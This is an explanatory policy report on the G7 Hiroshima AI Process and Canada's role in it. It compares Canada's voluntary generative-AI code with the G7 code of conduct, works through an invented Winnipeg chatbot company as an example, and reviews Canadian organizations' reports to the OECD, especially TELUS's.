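# Canada and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process: the international code of conduct, its reporting framework and Canada's own voluntary code

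## What the G7 agreed in 2023 and what Canada contributed

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima Process, their joint work on advanced artificial intelligence, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. By the end of that year, the member governments had agreed on a short set of Guiding Principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI systems (the G7 code). Canada took part in the talks and announced its own voluntary code (the Canadian code) a month before the G7 code appeared.

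The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) call it a non-enumerated member in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The group relied on two other bodies for its AI work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organization whose members adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the G7 texts of 2023 build on those principles. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which Canada and France launched in 2020, runs practical AI projects.

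Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) was Canada's lead department, under its minister at the time, François-Philippe Champagne. ISED was also trying to get the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) through Parliament, which Champagne had introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have placed requirements on private-sector organizations that develop or deploy "high-impact" AI systems, those with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. The bill left both the criteria for "high-impact" and the required measures to later regulations. In *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI*, Hemmadi (2023) reported for the business newsroom The Logic that those regulations would come at least two years after passage. AIDA never passed, but officials were still planning for it in 2023, and the Government of Canada's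 *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023) presented the Canadian code as a "critical bridge" to the law.

### From Gunma to the December framework

The G7's digital ministers met in Gunma, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Asia News Network (2023), every minister talked about AI, and one participant called the discussions "very intense". In the G7's ministerial declaration of April 2023, the ministers planned only further talks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), suggested topics such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation, and encouraged their leaders to take note. They also recognized that policy approaches "may vary across G7 members", and repeated this reservation in September and December. This reservation left Canada free to write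 a domestic code while it negotiated an international one.

At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May 2023, the G7 leaders issued a communiqué on 20 May that told the relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima Process through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, chaired the group (Iida 2024, *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, title slide). The group met online to discuss the risks and opportunities of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI*.

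Over July and August the OECD secretariat drafted a background report from the working group's input. The ministers met again by video on 7 September. The meeting lasted one hour, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), published by the host, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That is much too short to write a ministerial statement, so officials almost certainly drafted it beforehand. In the G7's ministerial statement of September 2023, the ministers promised their leaders both principles and a code, and listed ten candidate principles.

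By October the ten principles had grown to eleven. On 13 October the European Commission opened a stakeholder survey on the draft, which it announced alongside its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and the code of conduct. In their October 2023 statement, they also called on organizations developing advanced AI to commit to the code and instructed ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

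The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December. The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which they attached to the G7's ministerial statement of December 2023, has four parts:

- the OECD's report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI;
- the Guiding Principles, now in two versions, one for developers and one for all AI actors;
- the G7 code;
- project-based cooperation with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, including work against disinformation.

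Much of this was already public, but the projects and the principles for all AI actors were new in December. The ministers also added a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. They planned to seek support from governments outside the G7, set up a website naming the organizations that commit to the code, and propose monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD. The commitment to propose monitoring tools led to the later reporting framework.

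The G7 ministers described the package as the first successful international framework to combine guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) describes it more broadly as the world's first international framework, but the OECD's AI principles date from 2019 and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

### How the Guiding Principles and the G7 code relate

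In September, the ministers wrote that the principles "would form the basis for an international code of conduct". Each of the eleven principles is a one-sentence instruction followed by a paragraph or two of explanation. The G7 code turns the same eleven points into more detailed actions. The leaders released the two texts on the same day, but the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* still contains a commitment to "elaborate" a code, so anyone who reads the principles alone could conclude that the code came later.

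The ministers encourage all AI actors to follow the principles as relevant, but they call on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code, so a company that wants to make a public pledge makes it to the code. The G7 described the systems covered only as "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and generative systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this loose wording probably reflects a wish to adapt to future advances. The wording leaves each organization to judge whether its systems are advanced enough.

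The principles changed a good deal in the eight weeks between the ministers' first list and the final text. The table paraphrases both.

| | Ministers' list, 7 September 2023 | Final Guiding Principles, 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the whole lifecycle |
| 2 | Try to find and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment | The same, plus incidents and patterns of misuse where appropriate |
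| 3 | Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The same, with accountability as a stated aim |
| 4 | Share information with governments, civil society and academia | The same, plus industry and the reporting of incidents |
| 5 | Develop and disclose risk management plans and policies | Develop, implement and disclose them, on a risk-based approach |
| 6 | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards | Invest in and implement them, and add physical security |
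| 7 | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content | Develop authentication and provenance mechanisms where technically feasible |
| 8 | Prioritize research on societal, environmental and safety risks | Prioritize research on societal, safety and security risks |
| 9 | Prioritize AI for the world's greatest challenges | Essentially unchanged |
| 10 | Advance and align with recognized technical standards | Advance standards and adopt them where appropriate |
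| 11 | No equivalent | Implement data input measures and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Several principles became stronger, since implementing a policy is more demanding than disclosing one. Others gained an escape clause, and principle 8 no longer covered environmental risk.

The changes to Principle 11 are the most revealing. In September, ministers said only that they would keep considering copyright and data protection. The October draft, the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), called for "data input controls and audits". It asked organizations to commit to safeguards on personal data, copyrighted material and data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The final version's heading mentions personal data and intellectual property, but the audits were dropped. The text below it encourages organizations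 to manage data quality to reduce harmful bias, supports "appropriate transparency" about training datasets and tells organizations to comply with applicable law. At least one government must have wanted the softer wording, but the published texts don't show which.

The G7 added a twelfth principle because the first eleven were aimed at developers. In September, ministers had promised principles for those who deploy and use AI. They delivered these in December in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. They kept the eleven and applied them to everyone "when and as relevant and appropriate", acknowledging that only developers can carry out some elements. For example, a firm that rents access to another company's model cannot secure that model's weights. The twelfth principle asks for things any actor can do: improve its own and others' digital literacy,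 including awareness of risks such as disinformation, and share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa accurately describe the G7 code as building on eleven of the twelve principles in the finished package. Ministers added the twelfth a month after the code came out, so the code's drafters did not leave it out. Only the first eleven matter for a developer reporting on the code.

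### The evidence for Canada's part

The most specific claim about Canada's role comes from Mark Schaan, a senior assistant deputy minister at the Department of Industry (the legal name of ISED). He testified on 17 October 2023 before the House of Commons industry committee, which was studying Bill C-27. When the MP Brian Masse asked about the Canadian code, then three weeks old, Schaan began with the Gunma meeting, where the digital ministers had recommended that leaders take up generative AI. He said Canada "was very active in the development of the actual recommendation from ministers" (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence of meeting #89 for Industry, Science and Technology*, 2023).

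In Schaan's testimony, "the actual recommendation" most naturally means the one from Gunma, which started the process, though it could conceivably mean the September statement with its ten draft principles. It cannot mean the finished G7 code, because Schaan was speaking thirteen days before the leaders released it and referred to a code "that we imagine will emerge internationally". The testimony therefore suggests that Canada helped put generative AI on the G7's agenda. Schaan was vaguer about the later drafting, saying that Canada wanted to add value to the discussion of the principles and the code and would keep working on both.

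In June, Champagne had made a bolder claim about a different document, the voluntary code that the European Union and the United States were developing. The minister told the Collision technology conference in Toronto that "Canada is in the drafting", as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Canada part of U.S.-EU effort to draft voluntary AI code*. When Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission unveiled the project on 31 May, she said the finished text would go to G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*. If Canadian officials helped to write it, some of their wording may have reached the G7 by that route. However, no public source links any passage of the G7 code to the transatlantic draft or to a Canadian contribution within it.

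ISED's consultation in the summer of 2023 is better documented. *What We Heard*, the department's report, records seven roundtables between 10 August and 15 September, 24 written submissions, and 92 participating groups and individuals in all. They included the Canadian model developer Cohere, Microsoft, Anthropic, several banks, performers' and songwriters' associations, academics and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. ISED designed the consultation mainly to shape the Canadian code, but also to "inform and support" Canada's contributions to international talks on codes for generative AI. Some participants wanted the Canadian code to match work in the United States and the G7, which mattered most to firms that do business abroad, and some asked for definitions in line with international norms.

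The timing limits how much of this could have reached the negotiators, because the ministers adopted their ten principles on 7 September, eight days before the last roundtable. What ISED heard could still have shaped Canada's position during the September and October revisions, when negotiators added principle 11 and then softened it. Like that principle, the consultation dealt with privacy and copyright. Some participants wanted the Canadian code to cover them, while others objected that existing laws already did. It is unclear whether these comments influenced principle 11, because ISED has not published the position it took to the G7, and the ministers had listed both topics before the consultation ended.

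Like Canada, the European Commission consulted at home. It used its October survey to define the EU's position in the G7, as the headline of Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines to define EU position* indicates. The Commission asked about the draft G7 principles themselves. ISED's consultation was less directly linked to the G7 text because it had covered a Canadian draft.

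Nearly all the evidence of Canada's contribution comes from the Canadian government or from reporters quoting it, and the government had reasons to emphasize its influence. A briefing note for the prime minister, the Privy Council Office's *Risks Due to Advanced AI Systems* (2023), describes Canada as "fully engaged in the Hiroshima AI Process" in a suggested answer for Question Period that names no Canadian proposal. No public negotiating record attributes clauses to particular countries.

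Accounts from other participants confirm that Canada was present but add little about what it did. Japan's ministry listed Canada among those attending the September meeting. Iida's slides include Canada's G7 innovation ministers' meeting and summit among the earlier steps towards international AI principles, but those took place in 2018, when Canada held the presidency. *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the 2023 launch of the process to the G7 working group that Iida led. If all the ministers at Gunma were talking about AI, being "very active" there may not have set Canada apart.

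The American account most clearly qualifies the Canadian one. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which it wanted to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Canada among twenty countries that US officials consulted, along with Kenya, Chile and the Philippines. Being one of many governments consulted on an American initiative is a smaller role than drafting, but the list does not contradict Champagne, because those commitments were a separate text from the transatlantic code.

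The Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue* (2023), a news release issued on 3 November after the G7 code came out, quotes Champagne on Canada's "leading role" in AI governance. Its only statement about the G7 principles and code is that Canada's approach is "broadly aligned" with them, and it does not credit Canada with any provision of either.

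## Applying the two codes side by side

The two codes cover most of the same subjects, but an organization that follows one will not have done everything in the other. They also apply to different organizations. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), the Canadian code, is for developers of any generative system with general-purpose capabilities and for the managers who put such systems into operation.

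The Canadian code therefore covers systems based on how widely people can use them rather than how advanced they are. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples, and excludes generative tools for specific, low-risk jobs such as correcting grammar. A modest general-purpose model from a Canadian start-up could easily fall under the Canadian code without being advanced enough for the G7 code.

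### Who does what under the Canadian code

A developer chooses methods, collects and processes datasets, builds models or tests them. A manager puts a system into operation, controls its settings or access to it, or monitors it. One organization can be both. ISED (2023) specifies which role each of the 18 measures applies to, and whether the measure covers every advanced generative system or only those available to the public.

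| Principle | Measure (paraphrased) | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Set up a risk management framework, including staff training | All systems | All systems |
| | Share risk information and best practices with firms in complementary roles | All systems | All systems |
| | Use multiple lines of defence, including third-party audits before release | Public only | – |
| Safety | Assess reasonably foreseeable harms, including misuse | All systems | All systems |
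| | Take proportionate steps to reduce those harms | All systems | – |
| | Give downstream developers and managers guidance on use | All systems | – |
| Fairness and equity | Assess and curate training datasets | All systems | – |
| | Test for biased output and reduce it before release | All systems | – |
| Transparency | Publish capabilities and limitations | Public only | – |
| | Provide a free, reliable way to detect the system's output | Public only | – |
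| | Describe the types of training data and the steps taken on risk | Public only | – |
| | Clearly label systems that people could mistake for humans | – | All systems |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Monitor for harm after launch; inform the developer or restrict use | – | All systems |
| | Keep a database of reported incidents and provide updates | All systems | – |
| Validity and robustness | Test across many tasks and contexts before deployment | All systems | – |
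| | Red-team the system (attack it to find its weaknesses) | All systems | – |
| | Assess cybersecurity risk, including data poisoning, and reduce it | All systems | Public only |
| | Benchmark the model against recognized standards | All systems | – |

A developer thus has 12 measures to follow for any advanced generative system and 16 if the system is public. A manager has 5, or 6 if the system is public. An organization that both develops and manages a public system has all 18.

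ISED says it made the split because a widely available system attracts a wider range of harmful or inappropriate use. One odd result is that a bank that runs a general-purpose assistant only for its own staff has no cybersecurity measure to follow as a manager, although the assistant may well handle confidential data.

ISED has edited the code's introduction since 2023, replacing "firms" with "organizations" and removing a reference to AIDA, but it has not changed the measures or the roles they are assigned to.

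### Matching the measures to the G7 actions

The table lists the Canadian measures closest to each G7 action. Where no measure matches, it gives the general commitments in the Canadian code's introduction, which signatories also accept.

| G7 action | Main details in the G7 code | Closest Canadian measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle | Internal and independent external testing at several checkpoints; seven listed risks; traceable datasets and decisions | Harm assessment; harm reduction; bias testing; varied testing; red-teaming; benchmarking; third-party audits |
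| 2. Address vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Monitoring; rewards for outsiders who report flaws; incident records | Monitoring; incident database |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | A transparency report for each significant new release, with evaluation and red-teaming results | Capabilities and limitations; guidance for downstream firms |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Sharing with industry, governments, civil society and academia | Sharing with firms in complementary roles |
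| 5. Develop, implement and disclose governance policies | Risk management and privacy policies; staff training | Risk management framework |
| 6. Invest in security | Cybersecurity, physical security, protected model weights, insider-threat detection | Cybersecurity assessment |
| 7. Authenticate AI-generated content | Watermarks or provenance data where feasible; detection tools; labels | Detection method; labelling of human-like systems |
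| 8. Prioritize safety research | Research and investment in ways to reduce risk, including climate impacts | Introduction only: work with researchers on responsible AI |
| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | Climate, health, education and digital literacy | Introduction only: similar aims |
| 10. Advance technical standards | Contribution to standards and their use where appropriate | Introduction only: help develop and apply standards |
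| 11. Manage data inputs and protect personal data and intellectual property | Data quality, privacy-preserving training, respect for copyright | Dataset curation; description of training data |

The two codes differ most clearly in substance on the seven risks listed under action 1. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under the Canadian code, a developer assesses "reasonably foreseeable" harms, which for a powerful model could include all of these, but the code names none of them.

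G7 negotiators almost certainly took much of this list from the American company commitments of July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains nearly identical passages on weapons, cyber capabilities and self-replication. The G7 version adds nuclear risks, interference with critical infrastructure, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city. The American commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. That origin helps explain why the G7 list suits a frontier laboratory better than a small firm.

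The G7 provisions on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and insider threats also follow the American text. Under these provisions, developers store weights in a secure environment, limit access to them and run a program to detect insider threats. In its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce had asked for cybersecurity measures against insider threats, but the final Canadian code doesn't mention them.

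ISED relied on existing law for personal data and copyright. The Canadian code's introduction notes that signatories keep their existing legal obligations, for example under the federal private-sector privacy act. Baldridge and Sandhu, in *Uncovering gaps in Canada’s Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, criticize the Canadian code for not addressing copyrighted training material, an omission they think could lead to the disputes already seen elsewhere. The G7 code covers copyright but only encourages appropriate safeguards.

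Neither code gives governments early warning of a dangerous model. Pistillo and Stix (2024) compared several voluntary frameworks in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, a paper for the safety organization Apollo Research. They found that both codes provide for sharing information about capabilities, but neither requires organizations to share it before deployment. The pre-release audit in Canada's code doesn't close this gap, because the developer has no duty to show anyone the results.

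The two codes also differ in how an organization commits to them. ISED publishes a list of signatories to the Canadian code. The G7 code mentions organizations that "may endorse" it but sets out no procedure for endorsing or signing it. When it came out, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless called on developers to "sign and implement" it, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023).

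Habuka and Socol de la Osa find that the G7 members' national frameworks are highly interoperable with the G7 code. The Canadian and G7 codes fit that finding in that an organization can follow both without conflict, but it can't substitute one for the other.

### A sentence the two codes share

One instruction appears in both codes almost word for word, with nineteen consecutive words in common. Organizations are to establish policies, procedures and training so that staff are "familiar with their duties and the organization's risk management practices". This is part of the first accountability measure in the Canadian code and comes at the end of action 5 in the G7 code.

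The Canadian wording came first. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), the consultation draft of 16 August, contains the earliest known use of the phrase, and ISED kept it in the final code of 27 September. The G7 code followed on 30 October. The phrase does not appear in the White House commitments of July, the ten principles in the G7 ministers' statement of 7 September, or the draft principles that the European Commission put out for comment on 13 October.

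In the August draft of the Canadian code, the sentence also called for clearly defined roles and responsibilities. ISED had cut those words by September, and the G7 sentence lacks them too, so the G7 wording matches the final Canadian code more closely than the draft.

Two further passages in the G7 code resemble Canada's September text and do not appear in the October draft principles. Action 6 includes "performing an assessment of cybersecurity risks", which is close to the Canadian cybersecurity measure. Action 11 and the Canadian dataset measure both use the phrase "manage data quality" in connection with bias. These are ordinary phrases that two drafters could easily have chosen independently.

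The most likely explanation is that Canadian officials, who were working on both texts that autumn, brought their own wording to the G7, but this is unproven. The September and October G7 texts were short lists of principles, and the phrase may already have been in an unpublished draft of the G7 code. Both codes could also have drawn on a common source, such as the transatlantic draft that Champagne said Canada was helping to write.

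The sentence on staff training may have come from Canada, but the G7 borrowed far more from the United States. The G7 passage on cyber capabilities repeats 27 consecutive words from the White House commitments, and the passage on insider threats repeats 20.

### What the consultation changed

The consultation draft was stricter than the final Canadian code in several places, and respondents' objections explain many of the changes.

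Some respondents told ISED that small companies would struggle with red-teaming and "multiple lines of defence", and that lower-risk applications didn't need either. They feared that an impractical code, even a voluntary one, would make investors view Canadian firms less favourably. The August draft called for developers, deployers and operators to ensure internal and independent audits before and after launch. The final code limits the audits to developers of public systems and to the period before release.

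ISED conceded less on red-teaming, which remains a measure for every developer of an advanced generative system. The code has no exemption for small firms, and the word "proportionate" qualifies the measures on risk management, harm reduction and cybersecurity, but not those on audits or red-teaming. A ten-person company that releases its own general-purpose model to the public therefore still needs an outside auditor.

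**Trade secrets.** Some respondents wanted developers to disclose their datasets and training methods, with some details going only to vetted researchers. Others warned that disclosure could reveal intellectual property or lead to lawsuits, and the Chamber of Commerce asked for protection of confidential information. Under the August draft, developers would have provided "a meaningful explanation" of how they built the system, including where its training data came from. The final code largely gave companies what they wanted. Under it, the developer of a public system describes only the "types of training data" and the steps taken to address risks. A company could probably meet this by saying that it used licensed news articles and public web pages, without naming any.

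Respondents disagreed on whether the code should cover only frontier systems, all generative AI or all AI. Some wanted to exclude systems that organizations use internally. ISED chose to cover advanced generative systems with general-purpose capabilities. It kept internal systems in scope but applied fewer measures to them. It didn't add measures on privacy or copyright, or adopt a proposal for ethics boards.

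Many respondents were unsure how a "deployer" differed from an "operator", or whether an operator included ordinary users. ISED replaced both terms with "manager" and defined the role in a footnote. It also dropped fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as an example of how to reduce bias, after some respondents pointed out that it can make bias worse.

Baldridge and Sandhu, policy researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, count the loss of specific requirements for meaningful explainability and human oversight among the most significant changes. The August draft called for deployers and operators to "provide human oversight" of their systems. Under that heading, the final code calls for monitoring the systems, which an organization could do largely with software.

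### The 2025 guide for managers

ISED restored some of this detail in its *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*. The government announced the guide on 6 March 2025, according to the National Law Review. Operators of critical infrastructure already had advice from CFDIR in *Operationalizing the Gen-AI Voluntary Code of Conduct for Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024).

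ISED's guide suggests steps for carrying out each of the six manager measures. For monitoring, these include several feedback channels, regular checks for declining performance, and incident teams with clear escalation procedures. The guide describes managers as best placed to keep a "human in the loop", which partly answers the criticism about oversight. For transparency, it suggests that managers consider whether a chatbot needs to use personal pronouns or claim to have emotions.

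Much of the guide's most useful advice concerns buying a system. The code assigns managers no fairness measures because they usually do not control the training data. The guide suggests that they ask vendors for the results of bias tests across diverse populations and for documentation of training data sources, testing methods and known limitations.

The guide helps less with cost. It describes itself as flexible, "not a checklist", tells managers to act in proportion to risk, and points small and medium-sized organizations to a Canadian standard written for them. But some of its suggestions, such as procurement committees with technical, legal, ethical and business members, assume a fairly large organization. The guide is also only for managers, and the objections about audits and red-teaming now matter mainly to developers.

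### One chatbot under both codes

Suppose that Red River Assistant, an invented company in Winnipeg, has signed the Canadian code. It offers the public a chatbot that answers questions and drafts letters, running on a model that it rents from a large American developer. The company is a manager of a public system, so it has six measures:

- Write a risk management framework that covers who can shut the chatbot down, and train staff to use it.
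- Share what it learns about risks with its supplier and other firms in complementary roles.
- Assess foreseeable harms, such as bad medical advice or customers drafting fraudulent letters.
- Label the chatbot clearly as an AI system.
- Monitor it after launch and give users a way to report problems.
- Assess and reduce cybersecurity risks.

If the chatbot gives inaccurate health advice, an example ISED uses, the company first considers whether it can fix the problem with its own controls. If the model itself needs changing, the company reports the incident to the developer, which records it and updates the system as needed.

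The company doesn't have to red-team the model, commission an audit or describe the training data. Those measures are the responsibility of the American developer, but only if it has also signed the Canadian code. If it hasn't, no one has promised under the code to carry them out. Red River can ask for them in its contract, as the guide suggests, though a small customer may have little power to insist.

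Under the G7 code, the company has no actions to carry out because it isn't a developer. The separate G7 principles for all AI actors still apply to it where relevant.

The boundary between the two Canadian roles is less clear than it looks in the table. If Red River fine-tunes the rented model on its own customer records, it is collecting and processing datasets, which counts as development under the code. Testing also counts as development, yet ISED encourages managers in its guide to carry out adversarial testing. Following that advice probably shouldn't make a manager a developer, but ISED acknowledges that some organizations won't fit its categories. A company that fine-tunes a model would be wise to apply the developer measures at least to what it has changed, for example by testing the new version for bias and describing the data it added.

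If Red River trains its own general-purpose model and offers it to the public, it is both a developer and a manager, and the number of measures that apply to it rises from 6 to 18. The new measures include the third-party audit, red-teaming, benchmarking, an incident database and a free method for detecting the system's output. For detection, the code's near-term focus is audio and video rather than text.

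The G7 code now applies as well if the model is among the most advanced, which the company must judge for itself. If it decides that the model qualifies, completing all 18 Canadian measures would still leave it with work to do under the G7 code:

- Test for weapons, offensive cyber and self-replication risks where appropriate.
- Restrict access to the model weights, add physical security and set up insider-threat detection.
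- Publish its governance policies, and include evaluation and red-teaming results in a report on each significant release.
- Share safety information beyond its business partners, including with public authorities where appropriate.
- Adopt safeguards for personal data and intellectual property.
- Invest in safety research.

A company that started with the G7 code would have fewer measures to add under the Canadian one. It would still need a third-party audit before public release, since the G7 code calls for independent external testing but not an audit. It would have to publish a description of its training data, which the G7 code treats as optional, and make its detection method free to use. It would also need to benchmark the model against recognized standards and check for data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to corrupt a model. Finally, it would have to make a firm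 commitment to label any chatbot that people could mistake for a human, whereas the G7 code only encourages labels "where possible and appropriate".

Red River could save money by hiring one outside reviewer for both codes, if the reviewer audits the system before release and tests it for the risks listed in action 1.

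## Reporting to the OECD and reading the Canadian reports

The G7 set up the reporting framework because an organization can commit to the code of conduct without telling anyone what it has done to follow it. Organizations fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Five Canadian organizations had reported by the end of November 2026, starting with the telecommunications company TELUS.

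### From a promise to a questionnaire

The G7 ministers renewed their promise of monitoring tools in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. Their working group then asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor how organizations apply the code. G7 leaders backed a reporting framework in their Apulia communiqué that June.

The OECD tested a draft of the reporting framework between July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organizations from ten countries, including Canada, took part, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, universities and auditing firms. TELUS announced in *Advancing trustworthy AI globally* (2025) that it had taken part. After the pilot, the G7 wanted the OECD to compare the draft with existing frameworks and remove duplication.

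Version 1 of the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organizations to report, including Google, OpenAI, several Japanese technology companies and a Korean preparatory school. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after another pilot in seven countries. The OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organizations had pledged to use it. Fewer than half had done so by 30 November.

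### What a submission involves

An organization may report if it develops or deploys advanced AI systems and is based in an eligible jurisdiction. Eligible jurisdictions are OECD members, GPAI members and others that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026; "HAIP" stands for Hiroshima AI Process). Canada is an OECD member, so Canadian organizations meet the location requirement. The OECD defines "advanced" so broadly that the definition would exclude few companies that use AI.

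Both versions have the same seven sections, and the OECD links each section to actions in the G7 code.

| Section | G7 code actions | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
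| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Safety research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 39 | 31 |

Staff can draft answers in a Word document but must submit them through the OECD's website. In *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the OECD estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find the information and coordinate. A large company whose lawyers must approve every answer will surely need longer. Version 2.0 has an optional question about staff time and cost, and the answers may eventually allow a better estimate.

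According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, written before the launch of version 2.0, the OECD confirms that the organization is eligible, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but it does not assess whether the answers are true. It may ask for supporting information in private. It may also remove an organization from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting in ways that contradict its report, or going more than a year without submitting a new report. Being listed does not mean that the OECD endorses an organization or certifies that it complies with the G7 code.

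In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents tick boxes for many of their practices and add short descriptions, whereas version 1 consisted mostly of open questions. They also state whether they are model developers, application developers (who build products around AI models) or deployers (who put AI systems to use). The OECD recommends 30 of the 31 questions to model developers but only 22 to deployers. It directs the question about sources of training data only to model developers.

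Small firms also gain a realistic way to answer the security questions. They can tick a box stating that their contracts make the model or infrastructure provider responsible. Under version 1, a firm renting a model had to answer a question about protecting the model's weights, even though it might never have seen those weights.

Red River Assistant, the invented Winnipeg company, could now report as an application developer and probably also as a deployer, even though the G7 code doesn't cover it.

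Version 2.0 also has questions on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy. An organization that builds or uses them says whether it limits the tools they can access, requires human approval for sensitive actions, monitors them or logs what they do.

### TELUS's answers

TELUS published its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on 11 April 2025, using version 1. Most of the report concerns company-wide policies. Its main product example is a customer support tool based on generative AI, which TELUS launched in May 2024.

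Asked how it tests a system before moving it beyond development, TELUS replied that its AI projects go through a "Data Enablement Plan", an internal review covering responsible AI, privacy and security. Depending on the result, TELUS may use "purple teaming", in which staff from different fields attack a system together and work out how to fix it. The team writes up its methods, findings and remaining risks before the system goes into use.

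An outsider can confirm part of this, because TELUS links to a public description of purple teaming and mentions a public exercise at a conference in September 2024. But TELUS doesn't say how many systems it tested or what it found, and it gives no example of a product it delayed or changed as a result. It says only that it "may" use the method, so a reader can't tell whether the support tool went through it.

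The OECD also asked what TELUS publishes about the capabilities and limitations of its systems. TELUS pointed to a page of frequently asked questions about the support tool and to the tool's certification under ISO 31700-1, an international standard for building privacy into products. This is the best-supported answer discussed here, because anyone can read the page and a third party assessed the tool. However, the certificate covers privacy and doesn't measure how often the tool gets a billing question wrong. The OECD had also asked whether the published material included results from risk evaluations and red-teaming, and TELUS listed none.

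TELUS's answer on training data is much weaker. When the OECD asked whether it provides information about the sources of that data, TELUS answered "Yes", but it described the guidance that customers and employees receive on using its AI tools and named no data source. Under the Canadian code, which TELUS has signed, developers of public systems commit to describing the types of training data they used. That measure may not apply to TELUS if it rents its model, but TELUS doesn't identify a supplier, so an outsider cannot tell who is responsible for describing the data.

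TELUS also skipped parts of some questions. The question on information security had five parts, including access to model weights, how often the organization reviews its security measures, and insider threats. TELUS replied with a paragraph about designing security into projects from the start and addressed none of those three. Elsewhere it cited "ISO-41001", a standard for managing buildings and facilities, when it probably meant ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The OECD still published the answers, since it checks only that an answer exists.

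Some of TELUS's commitments are easier to test. The company says it clearly labels systems that people could mistake for humans, and a customer can check this by opening the support tool. This commitment closely follows a measure in the Canadian code. TELUS has also publicly promised not to use AI to generate images or art of Indigenous Peoples, and a single published image could show that it had broken that promise.

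Version 2.0 would make some of the omissions easier to see. For example, insider risk now has its own checklist, so a company would have to tick something or visibly leave it blank. A ticked box still wouldn't show how well the safeguard works.

### The other Canadian reports

TELUS Digital, a TELUS subsidiary that provides digital and customer services to other companies, reported on 28 May 2025. Its report gives more operational detail than its parent's. The company checks for vulnerabilities at least quarterly and sorts AI tools by the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. It also scores the risk of each system change and treats an average score of 3.5 or more as high risk.

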